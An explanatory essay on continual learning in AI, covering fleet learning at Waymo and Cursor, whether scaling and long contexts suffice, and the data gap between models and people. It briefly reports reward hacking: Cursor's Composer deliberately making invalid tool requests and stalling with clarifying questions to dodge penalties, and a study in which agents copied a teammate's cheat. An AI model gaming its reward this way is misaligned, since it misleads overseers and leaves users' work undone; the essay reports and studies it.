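Driving suits fleet learning because much of what one car learns about traffic applies to every other car. Waymo (2023), the driverless car company, wrote that its cars covered tens of thousands of miles within days, which it called equivalent to a lifetime of human driving. That figure is low for a lifetime, since someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 500,000 miles. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports on lessons from the fleet's first 200 million autonomous miles, which is about 400 such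 500,000-mile lifetimes and far more practice than a teenager needs to learn to drive.

Most of those miles probably taught the system little. Scale AI's *Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo Discusses Data-centric AI*, a summary of an older talk, says that more data on ordinary driving has limited value, while data on rare situations can change performance drastically. Waymo therefore uses other models to search for useful cases. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic" that picks out interesting or problematic moments in driving logs and gives feedback on how well the car drove. An outside summary, kvynlim's *Waymo Safety Methodology*, adds that Waymo tests improvements in simulation and puts them on the road only after a safety check. One car's difficult moment can therefore improve the whole fleet, but only after Waymo has done a good deal of work.

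Waymo's cars have improved for reasons besides pooled experience. The project began in 2009 with many specialised models and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. Waymo (2026) says this lets it benefit from the same scaling laws as large language models, meaning the regular gains from larger models, more data and more computing power.

Shared experience is harder to collect with household robots. Patel argues that the hardware is already good enough, because people with very little training can operate today's robots remotely and do useful work. He says robots lack a person's ability to learn, so developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach them to pick up dishes or fold laundry. Pooling would help with skills that carry over between homes, such as gripping a wet plate, but not with learning where each family keeps its plates. Jackson and colleagues note that robots' surroundings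 are much harder to simulate accurately, so simulation is less of a substitute for real experience than it is in coding. A company would need many robots at work before it had much experience to pool, but customers have little reason to buy robots until they are useful.

### Knowledge that stays in one company

Companies are often least willing to share the records that would teach a model most about a job. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' content, which already keeps a lot of office work out of the pool. Patel's essay on automated firms suggests that companies may become more protective, because if anyone can copy skilled AI workers, a company's main remaining advantage is its specialised knowledge and data. He writes that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers but couldn't get Tesla's driving model, or the millions of hours of driving behind it, without stealing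 them. Mega-Sundar avoids this problem because all its copies work for one firm, but an AI company whose customers compete with one another cannot.

The law can also restrict this pooling. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel in November 2025 that Microsoft had to create an "EU Data Boundary", which limits where it can send European customers' requests. A central training run that used those customers' records would probably face similar limits.

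Even if every customer agreed to share, some lessons from one customer would be wrong for another. In the finance office, the manager wants refunds on a separate line, but another company's manager may want them combined with sales. A shared model trained on both managers' corrections might learn neither rule, or apply one company's rule to the other. Patel gives broader examples of knowledge that cannot go into a shared training run, such as how an organisation fits together and how to work with the people in it. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work, which would reduce such conflicts but leave less data for each version.

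An agent that learns from a single user avoids conflicts between customers but has very little data. In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one that learns at two speeds. When the agent fails at tasks, a language model uses the failures to write short instructions, which take effect immediately. The agent's weights change only after it has collected enough later attempts, which takes days or longer, and only while the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting.

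On a test that simulated 44 workdays, the instructions alone improved accuracy by up to 32% in relative terms. With both the instructions and weight updates, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 21.4% to 40.6%, almost matching the 41.1% that GPT-5.2 scored without either kind of learning. This is encouraging for learning without a fleet of copies, though the agent got feedback after every round of work.

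### Late feedback and bad lessons

Cursor can tell almost immediately whether a programmer has accepted a Tab suggestion. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours before anyone checks on them. Feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

Other work takes much longer to judge. Patel's examples include building a business and winning court cases. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun events thousands of times to find out which decision mattered. If a shared model changed every five hours, feedback that arrived after six months would apply to a version almost 900 releases old. Cursor's method depends on data from the current version or one very close to it, so it could not easily use that feedback. A weekly thumbs up would arrive sooner, but it wouldn't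 show which of the week's decisions were good.

Pooling can also spread bad habits to every copy. Cursor originally discarded attempts in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

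Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because users want their work done and will complain. Those complaints reveal the trick, and a single correction can then reach every copy. This works less well for errors that users don't notice, such as a plausible but wrong figure in a report. Bad habits can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in a shared record. It is still unknown whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or training set does lasting harm.

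### Would the first lab pull away?

If fleet learning works well, the company with the most copies in use will collect the most experience, improve its model fastest and attract still more customers. Patel put this argument to Nadella in their interview, saying that copies of the leading model could learn every job in the economy and combine what they learned, in a feedback loop that "almost looks like a sort of intelligence explosion".

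Nadella agreed that if a single model saw all the data and learned continually, it would be "game set match". He doubted this would happen, because customers already use several models for coding, just as they use several kinds of database. He expected some advantage from more data, but not in every industry, region and type of customer at once. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models, so Nadella has a commercial interest in a market with several winners.

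A month later, Patel gave his own reasons to doubt a runaway lead. He expects continual learning to arrive gradually, so he thinks other labs will use the first version, work out how it was done, then copy and improve it. He also points out that earlier advantages that were supposed to compound, such as synthetic data and user engagement with chatbots, have done very little to reduce competition. The leading labs keep overtaking one another, perhaps because they hire each other's staff, hear rumours and reverse-engineer each other's products.

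A rival that copies the leader's method still lacks the leader's records. Patel's best answer to this problem is that learning has diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. He doubts the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed. He suggests the gains might follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in copies brings the same proportional improvement. If each tenfold increase halved the error rate, a lab with twice as many copies as its rival would make about 19% fewer errors. A lab with ten times as many copies would make half the errors, which could still be enough to win most customers.

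Returns would diminish more slowly in work where rare events matter. If something happens once in a million tasks and each copy does ten tasks a day, 100,000 copies will see it about once a day, and 1,000 copies about once every 100 days. Dolgov's remarks about rare situations suggest that driving is this kind of work. A large fleet could keep its advantage longer in driving than in consulting, if Patel is right that consulting involves few rare events.

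The advantage may also go to companies that don't train the largest models. Nadella said AI labs could suffer a "winner's curse", in which a lab does the hard work of building a model and a company with better data then trains an open model to compete with it. Cursor has done much the same, building Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 and collecting its users' reactions itself.

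## 2025 to 2026: The case that scaling is enough

Fleet learning still depends on changing a model's weights after release. Some people at the leading companies think even that may be unnecessary. They expect that longer context windows and more of the training developers already do will produce a model that can learn a job by reading about it and trying it. If they are right, AI could automate most office work without anyone solving continual learning.

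### Spreading the cost of training

Patel doubts that scaling is enough, but he states the case for it clearly in his 2026 essay on learning on the job for the Dwarkesh Podcast. The argument is that using RLVR to train a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings teaches it general habits of problem solving, such as how to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. This training takes a huge amount of practice, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The model then learns what a particular job requires from its context window, and it already needs few examples to learn that way. If the window could hold six months of work, the model would not need to store any of that work in its weights.

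Invented figures can illustrate the cost argument. Suppose a company spends $20,000 training an analyst who then writes a weekly report for ten years, which comes to about $38 of training per report. An AI lab has to spend $20 million, a thousand times as much, to teach a model the same skill. If the model writes 100 million reports, its training costs 20 cents per report. But if only one company needs the skill, the lab has to recover about $38,000 on each of that company's 520 reports.

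Spreading the cost therefore works for skills that many customers share, but other skills have to come from the context window. An employee who takes in 40,000 tokens a day would take in about 44 million in three years. The research group Epoch AI sees very long contexts as a possible route to continual learning. It calculated that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year, a rate at which a million-token window would reach 44 million in just over a year. But the leading products' windows have stayed at about a million tokens since 2025. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts need better hardware and algorithms to be affordable, and that longer training runs slow research.

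### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the case in detail in a February 2026 conversation with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He still holds a view he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which is that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients: computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, numerical stability and a training goal that keeps working at larger scales.

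Amodei thinks reinforcement learning follows the same pattern as pretraining. Scores on maths contests rise with the logarithm of training time, and he said Anthropic sees the same trend on a wide variety of other tasks. On this trend, each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points, so progress is predictable but each gain takes much more training than the last.

Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise as pretraining did. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of literary text and predicted other kinds of writing poorly. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, which amounted to a crude linear regression, though it had never seen the task in that form. Reinforcement learning began with maths contests, moved on to code and is now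 spreading to many other tasks.

In December 2025, Patel had asked why labs pay for practice environments one skill at a time. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety in the environments for the model to handle tasks it has not practised. It does not build them to cover every skill, just as pretraining does not cover every possible sentence.

He accepted that models need far more data than people and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it doesn't matter. He placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning.

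Amodei thought broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He was more confident that these methods would generate trillions of dollars in revenue. He also saw a good chance that continual learning would arrive within a year or two, so his forecast doesn't depend on scaling being enough.

Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, with about even odds. The system would study Patel's old interviews and the history of edits, read viewers' reactions, and question him and his staff. This partly answers the objection that much of what a job requires is unwritten, because the AI would collect that information itself. But video takes up so much of the context window that the system would have to work from notes on most of what it had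 watched.

### Learning a program by reading it

Amodei's best evidence comes from coding. He said a new programmer might need six months to understand a company's software, while a model can read the code into its context window. Users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, and some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves.

Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory. Amodei replied that this supports his point, since the model gets everything it needs from the context window. Coding shows that reading can replace months of learning on the job when the knowledge is written down. It is unclear how many other jobs are like that, and OpenAI's engineers had to write down a great deal before their data agent could do its work.

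Patel also questioned the gains, citing a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei said the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous, and put the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Some engineers there had stopped writing code, so such a small speed-up suggests that other parts of the work had become the bottleneck.

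By then Patel rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips from a transcript, up from the five out of ten he gave them on his podcast tasks in June 2025. He still hired people for the work. His scores are one user's impression, but they suggest that models can become more competent without getting better at learning on the job.

### Aeroplanes and birds

Nathan Lambert had made a similar case in 2025, in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks Patel is wrong to want language models to be more like people. He wrote that the AI industry is no longer trying to build a bird, but to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as it can. He expects language-model systems to learn continually, but not in the way people do.

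Lambert and Patel are partly arguing about different things. Lambert considers existing models to be AGI already and suggests that people may want AI to assist workers rather than replace them, while Patel's forecast is about replacing them. AI could keep improving as Lambert expects, and Patel could still be right about how many whole jobs it can do.

Lambert's evidence was that models pick up context very quickly and that ChatGPT's memory had become much better for him. He also quoted François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, who saw no clear difference between adapting to a new task and learning on the fly. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether a system can learn new patterns on the spot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to MindStudio. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and OpenAI credits that model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and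 alignment. Learning within a session can evidently improve very fast, but the puzzles do not test the separate ability to keep what was learned for the next session.

Better models may also make better use of notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant saved note about apples, while Claude ignored it. The post predicts that stored notes and longer contexts will together become a useful form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

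In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert wrote that training models from start to finish on very long tasks, such as running real scientific experiments, would take major discoveries and better infrastructure. He considers such training closely connected to continual learning, so this view is in tension with his claim that scaling will deliver human-like learning "for free".

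### Can a thousand copies try it?

Patel's main objection in his 2026 essay is that a checkable task must also have "grindability", meaning that developers can repeat it cheaply. To train a coding agent, for example, they can make a thousand identical copies of a program with a missing feature and have agents work on them all at once.

Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The results are easy to check, such as whether an order went through. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them, so the developer has to build imitations of Amazon, Gmail or Slack, which takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why computer use improved more slowly than coding. He also mentions that pretraining includes less high-quality visual data and that video fills the context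 window quickly.

Repetition matters because a pass or a fail carries so little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one result, measured in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt graded only as pass or fail gives at most 1 bit of information on average, when the chance of passing is 50%. When the chance is 1%, it gives only 0.08 bits, even if the attempt ran to 100,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model learns by predicting every token. The philosopher Toby Ord's main complaint in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* is that reinforcement learning is inefficient. He writes that much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a million-fold increase in pretraining, and that labs have since shifted towards reinforcement learning.

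A developer can make up for weak feedback with thousands of attempts only where that many attempts are possible. Patel asks how anyone could design a practice environment to teach an AI Lyndon Johnson's political skill, or Elon Musk's ability to start a rocket company. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed go further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

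Models have become much better at using computers since Patel and Amodei discussed it. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from about 15% in late 2024 to 65% to 70% by February 2026. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a verified version of the test, on which people score 72.4%, according to Future Humanism (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August.

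Longer tasks are harder. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% at launch in June. By August, Claude Opus 5 completed 44.33% of the tasks in full, according to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*. OpenAI then reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures probably include partial credit, since TechRadar lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% in the same comparison, rather than 44.33%.

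This progress is consistent with Patel's theory. He predicted that computer use would improve rapidly once AI could build good copies of real software, and the longer test runs on 31 websites that its creators host. But the results undermine computer use as an example of a limit that AI is slow to overcome. The theory now depends on work that nobody can simulate, such as running an election campaign or pleasing one particular manager.

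### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context. Steven Byrnes thinks this misses the hard part. He argues that longer contexts help a model keep track of information, but that people also build new knowledge on top of old for decades, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

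Byrnes imagines training a network of the kind used in language models to predict each move DQN makes as it learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The network's weights are then frozen. Byrnes doesn't think the frozen network could keep improving for another ten million moves, as a real learning algorithm might, because it would have to reproduce in its temporary calculations everything that DQN does by changing its weights millions of times. For the same reason, he doubts that a model can learn how to learn by imitating what people write. It may be able to imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between.

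He also proposes an experiment in which researchers train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at hard problems the books don't cover. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The network has to work through all this in a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token, and then it starts again with the same weights.

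Critics reply that the model can write down each idea after working it out. When it processes later tokens, it can use the stored keys and values for that explanation much as it uses its weights. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing explanations it can use. Byrnes answers that these notes are just more textbook and that the model would still lack the background to understand them, but nobody has run an experiment to test this.

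His argument applies most strongly to whole new fields, where each concept depends on several others. A model working as an analyst that learns a finance director's preferences is adding a little to a subject it already knows well. AI research may also need fewer new concepts than the invention of linear algebra did. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so a model with fixed weights can do a good deal of original work. This doesn't show whether such models could keep building on their own discoveries for years.

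### Results that would decide it

The case for scaling depends on skills learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones. Patel thinks Amodei hinted at a weakness here when he explained that models may do worse on long contexts if they were trained on short ones. Patel asks how training on office tasks could prepare an agent to build a business from scratch if skills don't carry over to longer contexts. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was describing what happens when a company doesn't train on long contexts, and GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at almost a million tokens suggests that the problem is fixable.

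The longer computer tasks are better evidence. They have an average of 27 checkpoints each, and Claude Opus 5 earned 77.67% with partial credit. If it had that chance of passing each checkpoint independently, it would complete only about 0.1% of tasks (0.7767²⁷). It completed 44%, and earned an average of about 60% on the rest, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain its failures. *OSWorld2.0* traces the failures of the models available in June to losing track of constraints, missing information that arrived midway, guessing instead of asking, and not checking the work. Good employees also make these mistakes when they are new, but they learn to avoid them.

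A cleaner test would be to train a model only on tasks of up to an hour, then measure it on tasks that take a day, a week and a month. Amodei's case would be much stronger if the model improved at all lengths together. If it improved at long tasks only after training on long tasks, that would make Patel's case much stronger, because a developer can't run thousands of six-month attempts with a real manager.

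Skills also have to carry over from work that a computer can score to work that it can't. Amodei said this was already happening to a substantial degree, but gave no figures. He still had doubts about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. A developer could test this by training a model further on maths and code alone, then asking experts to compare its plans or essays with the earlier version's without telling them which model produced which. Patel calls the question open, and wonders whether spending a trillion dollars on practice environments, instead of billions, would produce a fully general learner.

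Amodei's forecast about the video editor will be another test by early 2029. A system that matched Patel's editor with fixed weights would be strong evidence for scaling, but one that did so by updating its weights would support Patel's view of what was missing, even if it arrived on Amodei's schedule.

### Leaving it out on purpose

Amodei has also suggested that AI companies might choose to do without continual learning. In February 2026 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that fixed weights make it easier to keep AI aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend, because millions of copies in different situations are all the same agent. Learning on the job would create new alignment problems, he said, and he doubted that it was necessary. He said that leaving it out might be one way to make AI safe, perhaps under an international treaty. He remained sceptical of such treaties,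 but thought this kind of limit might at least be considered.

scychan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that many current methods for testing and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning. Lambert worries more that companies could use a rapid, personal feedback loop against their users' interests, and he would rather they did not offer continual learning to the public.

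In the same month as the Douthat interview, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning. If models with fixed weights can do most jobs, a company could hold back on continual learning and lose little business. If Patel is right that they can't, it would lose customers to any rival that didn't hold back.

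## 2026: The dispute over the million-fold data gap

Amodei has called the amount of data that models need a puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter. In June 2026 Patel argued that it shows how little models have improved at learning. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* attributes most recent progress to more and better data, and puts the data gap between models and people at close to a million-fold. That is near the high end of the range Patel's own numbers support. But even at the low end, making models larger would not be enough on its own to close the gap, if the usual formula for their performance holds.

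### Counting the words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

He rounds this to 200 million tokens. A word is often slightly more than one token, but this hardly affects the comparison. He says leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

| Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million |
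|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) | 75,000 |
| 36 trillion (Qwen 3) | 180,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1 million |
| 500 trillion | 2.5 million |

A million-fold gap therefore requires more than five times as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen 3. However, the person in Patel's comparison takes in almost 12 million words a year, while recordings of young children suggest a few million a year. At that lower rate, every multiple in the table would be two or three times as large.

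Patel also counts the training that follows pretraining. To produce training material for AI labs, companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit specialists, including lawyers who write realistic merger documents and people who turn old files into polished Word documents. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

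### What unlimited size would save

Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. Perhaps they are simply too small. To test this, he uses a scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

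L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is that from having too little data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a lab with a fixed computing budget has to trade size against data. It has the best balance when a small shift either way leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when:

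aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ

The size term is then b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. If N grows without limit, the size term vanishes. The lab can then cut its data to a smaller amount D′ until the data term alone equals the old total:

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ, so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the Chinchilla exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the data requirement falls by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Increasing the model from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 4.5. Patel says different constants wouldn't change the conclusion. A corrected fit from 2024, with exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, gives a factor of about 7 instead of 8.5.

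The assumption of balanced training matters more. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, write that labs give leading models up to 100 times as much data as the balanced amount, because a small model is cheaper to run. In such a model the size term is about three times the data term, so removing it saves much more:

(1 + (b/a) × 100ᵇ)^(1/b) ≈ 140

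That would shrink a 50,000-fold gap to about 360-fold, and a million-fold gap to about 7,000-fold. Patel's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin than his factor of 10 suggests.

All these figures rely on applying the formula far outside the range it was fitted to. The Chinchilla researchers fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on roughly 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Patel applies it to a model with unlimited parameters and to a childhood's 200 million tokens, one twenty-fifth of the smallest amount they used. The formula also describes only training in which the model sees each token once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimated that a different training method could reduce the data needed fivefold, also with 200 million tokens.

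Better methods could change the curve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models on a private collection of code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, from February 2026. The faster fall could reflect better learning, more data or more compute, because the loss doesn't show how much data each model needed.

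Loss is also an odd measure of human learning. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so no amount of reading would bring a person to the loss in Patel's calculation. Loss also leaves out part of what models can do, because it measures how well a pretrained model compresses text, before any reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So while the scaling law suggests that a bigger model couldn't learn to predict text this well from a childhood's worth of words, it doesn't show how much data a model would need to do a person's job.

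### What the genome can hold

One objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution gave people their own pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store a pretrained model. He puts the genome at 3 GB, but its 3 billion base pairs need only 2 bits each, or 0.75 GB in total. A model with 5 trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much. The genome has only 0.00006 bits for each synapse in the brain, so it cannot specify the strength of each one individually.

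Evolution can still provide a good way to learn. Patel thinks it found the equivalent of a model's training settings and loss functions, which determine what the brain learns from its experience. A small addition to what a system is rewarded for can have large effects. DeepMind's Agent57, helped by a built-in reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test, including games where points are very rare.

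The genome is therefore too small to hold much inherited knowledge, but it could encode a talent for learning. This supports Patel's view that models lack something people have. It also means the missing part could fit in a few pages of code, though nobody yet knows what that code would be.

### Sight, sound and touch

Children also learn from everything they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. His figure of about a million tokens for an hour of video gives a consistent total of about 100 billion, since 18 years contain about 105,000 waking hours.

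Measured in bits, however, a 12-year-old has had about 15 times as much data as a leading model. Measurements of guinea pig retinas, published in 2006, suggest that each fibre of the human optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second. With a million fibres per eye and an allowance for the overlap between the eyes, that comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits of visual signal by age 12. The model's 40 trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at 4 bits per token. But one moment of sight is usually much like the last, and the count doesn't show how much of the signal the child learns from.

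Patel replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else without much of this data. Steven Byrnes makes the same argument, and thinks, from memory, that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. He says that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are still about as capable as others except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He adds that anyone who counts a child's vision should also count the images in a model's training data.

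This is a strong reply to the idea that people learn well because they see so much. It is weaker against the idea that physical experience matters, because blind children still handle objects, move around and learn what their actions do. A small amount of this experience might teach most of what a child needs. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no source, and a child in a signing family may see a lot of language.

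### Twenty hours of driving lessons

Patel's other example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if the teenager's 16 years of learning how objects move count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more.

His range fits one company better than the other. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. If cars average 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles took 8 million hours, or 86 times as long. At the same speed, the 10 billion miles Tesla's customers have driven with its supervised driving system took 400 million hours, or about 4,300 times as long. These comparisons are rough, because Waymo has also trained on billions of simulated miles, many of Tesla's recorded miles probably did not improve its system, and a teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a beginner.

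Self-driving systems also have to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 GB of memory, enough for at most 32 billion 4-bit parameters, about 1/3,000 of the number of synapses in the brain. If driving follows a scaling law like Chinchilla's, a model this small needs much more data than a larger one would, and no amount of data can remove the error that comes from its size.

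Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with a fleet's records. But he argues that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read for the equivalent of 18 years, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks that if one existed, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

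His opponent in that exchange replied that such a model might be too big for a car's computer, and estimated about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tested this. Two years is still far more than 30 hours, but much less than a fleet collects.

### Does the gap dissolve?

Together, these objections support the view that most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison. People bring years of knowledge to a new task, as Dubey and colleagues showed with platform games, while a network usually starts from random weights. The brain is also far larger than most models. And because new text has been cheap, labs have had little reason to make models learn as much as possible from each page.

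On this view, much of the remaining gap exists because labs have not yet widely applied known methods to language models. The main one is planning inside a learned model of the world, which gave EfficientZero most of its advantage. Language models learn a good deal about how the world works, but they don't practise in a learned simulation during reinforcement learning. Replay, synthetic data and built-in rewards for curiosity could also help. Most of these methods use more computation for each real example, so closing the gap would make training more expensive.

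Nobody has shown that the savings add up to a factor of 50,000, and they overlap. For example, Kim, Kotha and colleagues got part of their fivefold saving by averaging several models, which is partly a way of using more parameters.

Byrnes doubts that imagined practice explains much of the human advantage. Someone playing chess in their head or going over yesterday's conversation pays little attention to their surroundings, so imagined experience replaces real experience instead of adding to it. That argument is weaker for replay during sleep, when the brain takes in little anyway.

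He grants that describing the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but thinks it is wrong. The brain keeps learning throughout life, doesn't learn by directly imitating recorded outputs, and has circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. He expects researchers to find a much better algorithm that could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card.

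Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, agrees that something fundamental is missing but concludes that AGI is not close, because nobody knows how to supply it. The size of the gap is compatible with both conclusions because it doesn't show how hard a better algorithm would be to find. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, treats this difficulty as the main uncertainty and frames it as how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

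### Learning within a session

*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's figure but argues that it measures "the wrong loop". An adult who takes up a new skill has already had a childhood and an education. The closest equivalent for a language model is in-context learning, which also starts after a long period of training. A reader of Patel's essay suggested that models may need much less material than people do to learn a new language in context.

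In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt draws on his experience with large programs to estimate that a leading model can understand one after an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks. The model's understanding then levels off, and it can't match someone who has worked on the program for two years. He thinks models from about 2024 and early 2025 could match perhaps a day of human learning. These are one researcher's impressions, but they suggest that models are quickly catching up with what people learn over short periods and are still far behind what people learn over long ones.

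Patel's best reply is that labs spend a lot of money on experts. He says educated people don't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model still needs huge amounts of expert material. This spending can make sense even if models could learn the skill in context, because training a skill into a model makes it available to every user. But if a few pages of instructions could get a model to write merger documents to a professional standard, labs would have much less reason to hire hundreds of lawyers.

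### Did data or algorithms drive progress?

Patel's essay also argues that data has been the main driver of AI progress. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can train on a leading model's answers, but those answers don't reveal the techniques used to train it, so he infers that data matters more than technique. The inference is loose, since Patel has also said that labs learn from each other's staff and from rumours.

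In September 2026, Patel and Han tested the claim for pretraining. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets. Compared with the 2019 versions, the 2025 text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Those factors multiply to 44, but using the new text and recipe together saved only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the gains overlapped.

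Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3's. They acknowledge that small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered text. They also say that many new recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not show.

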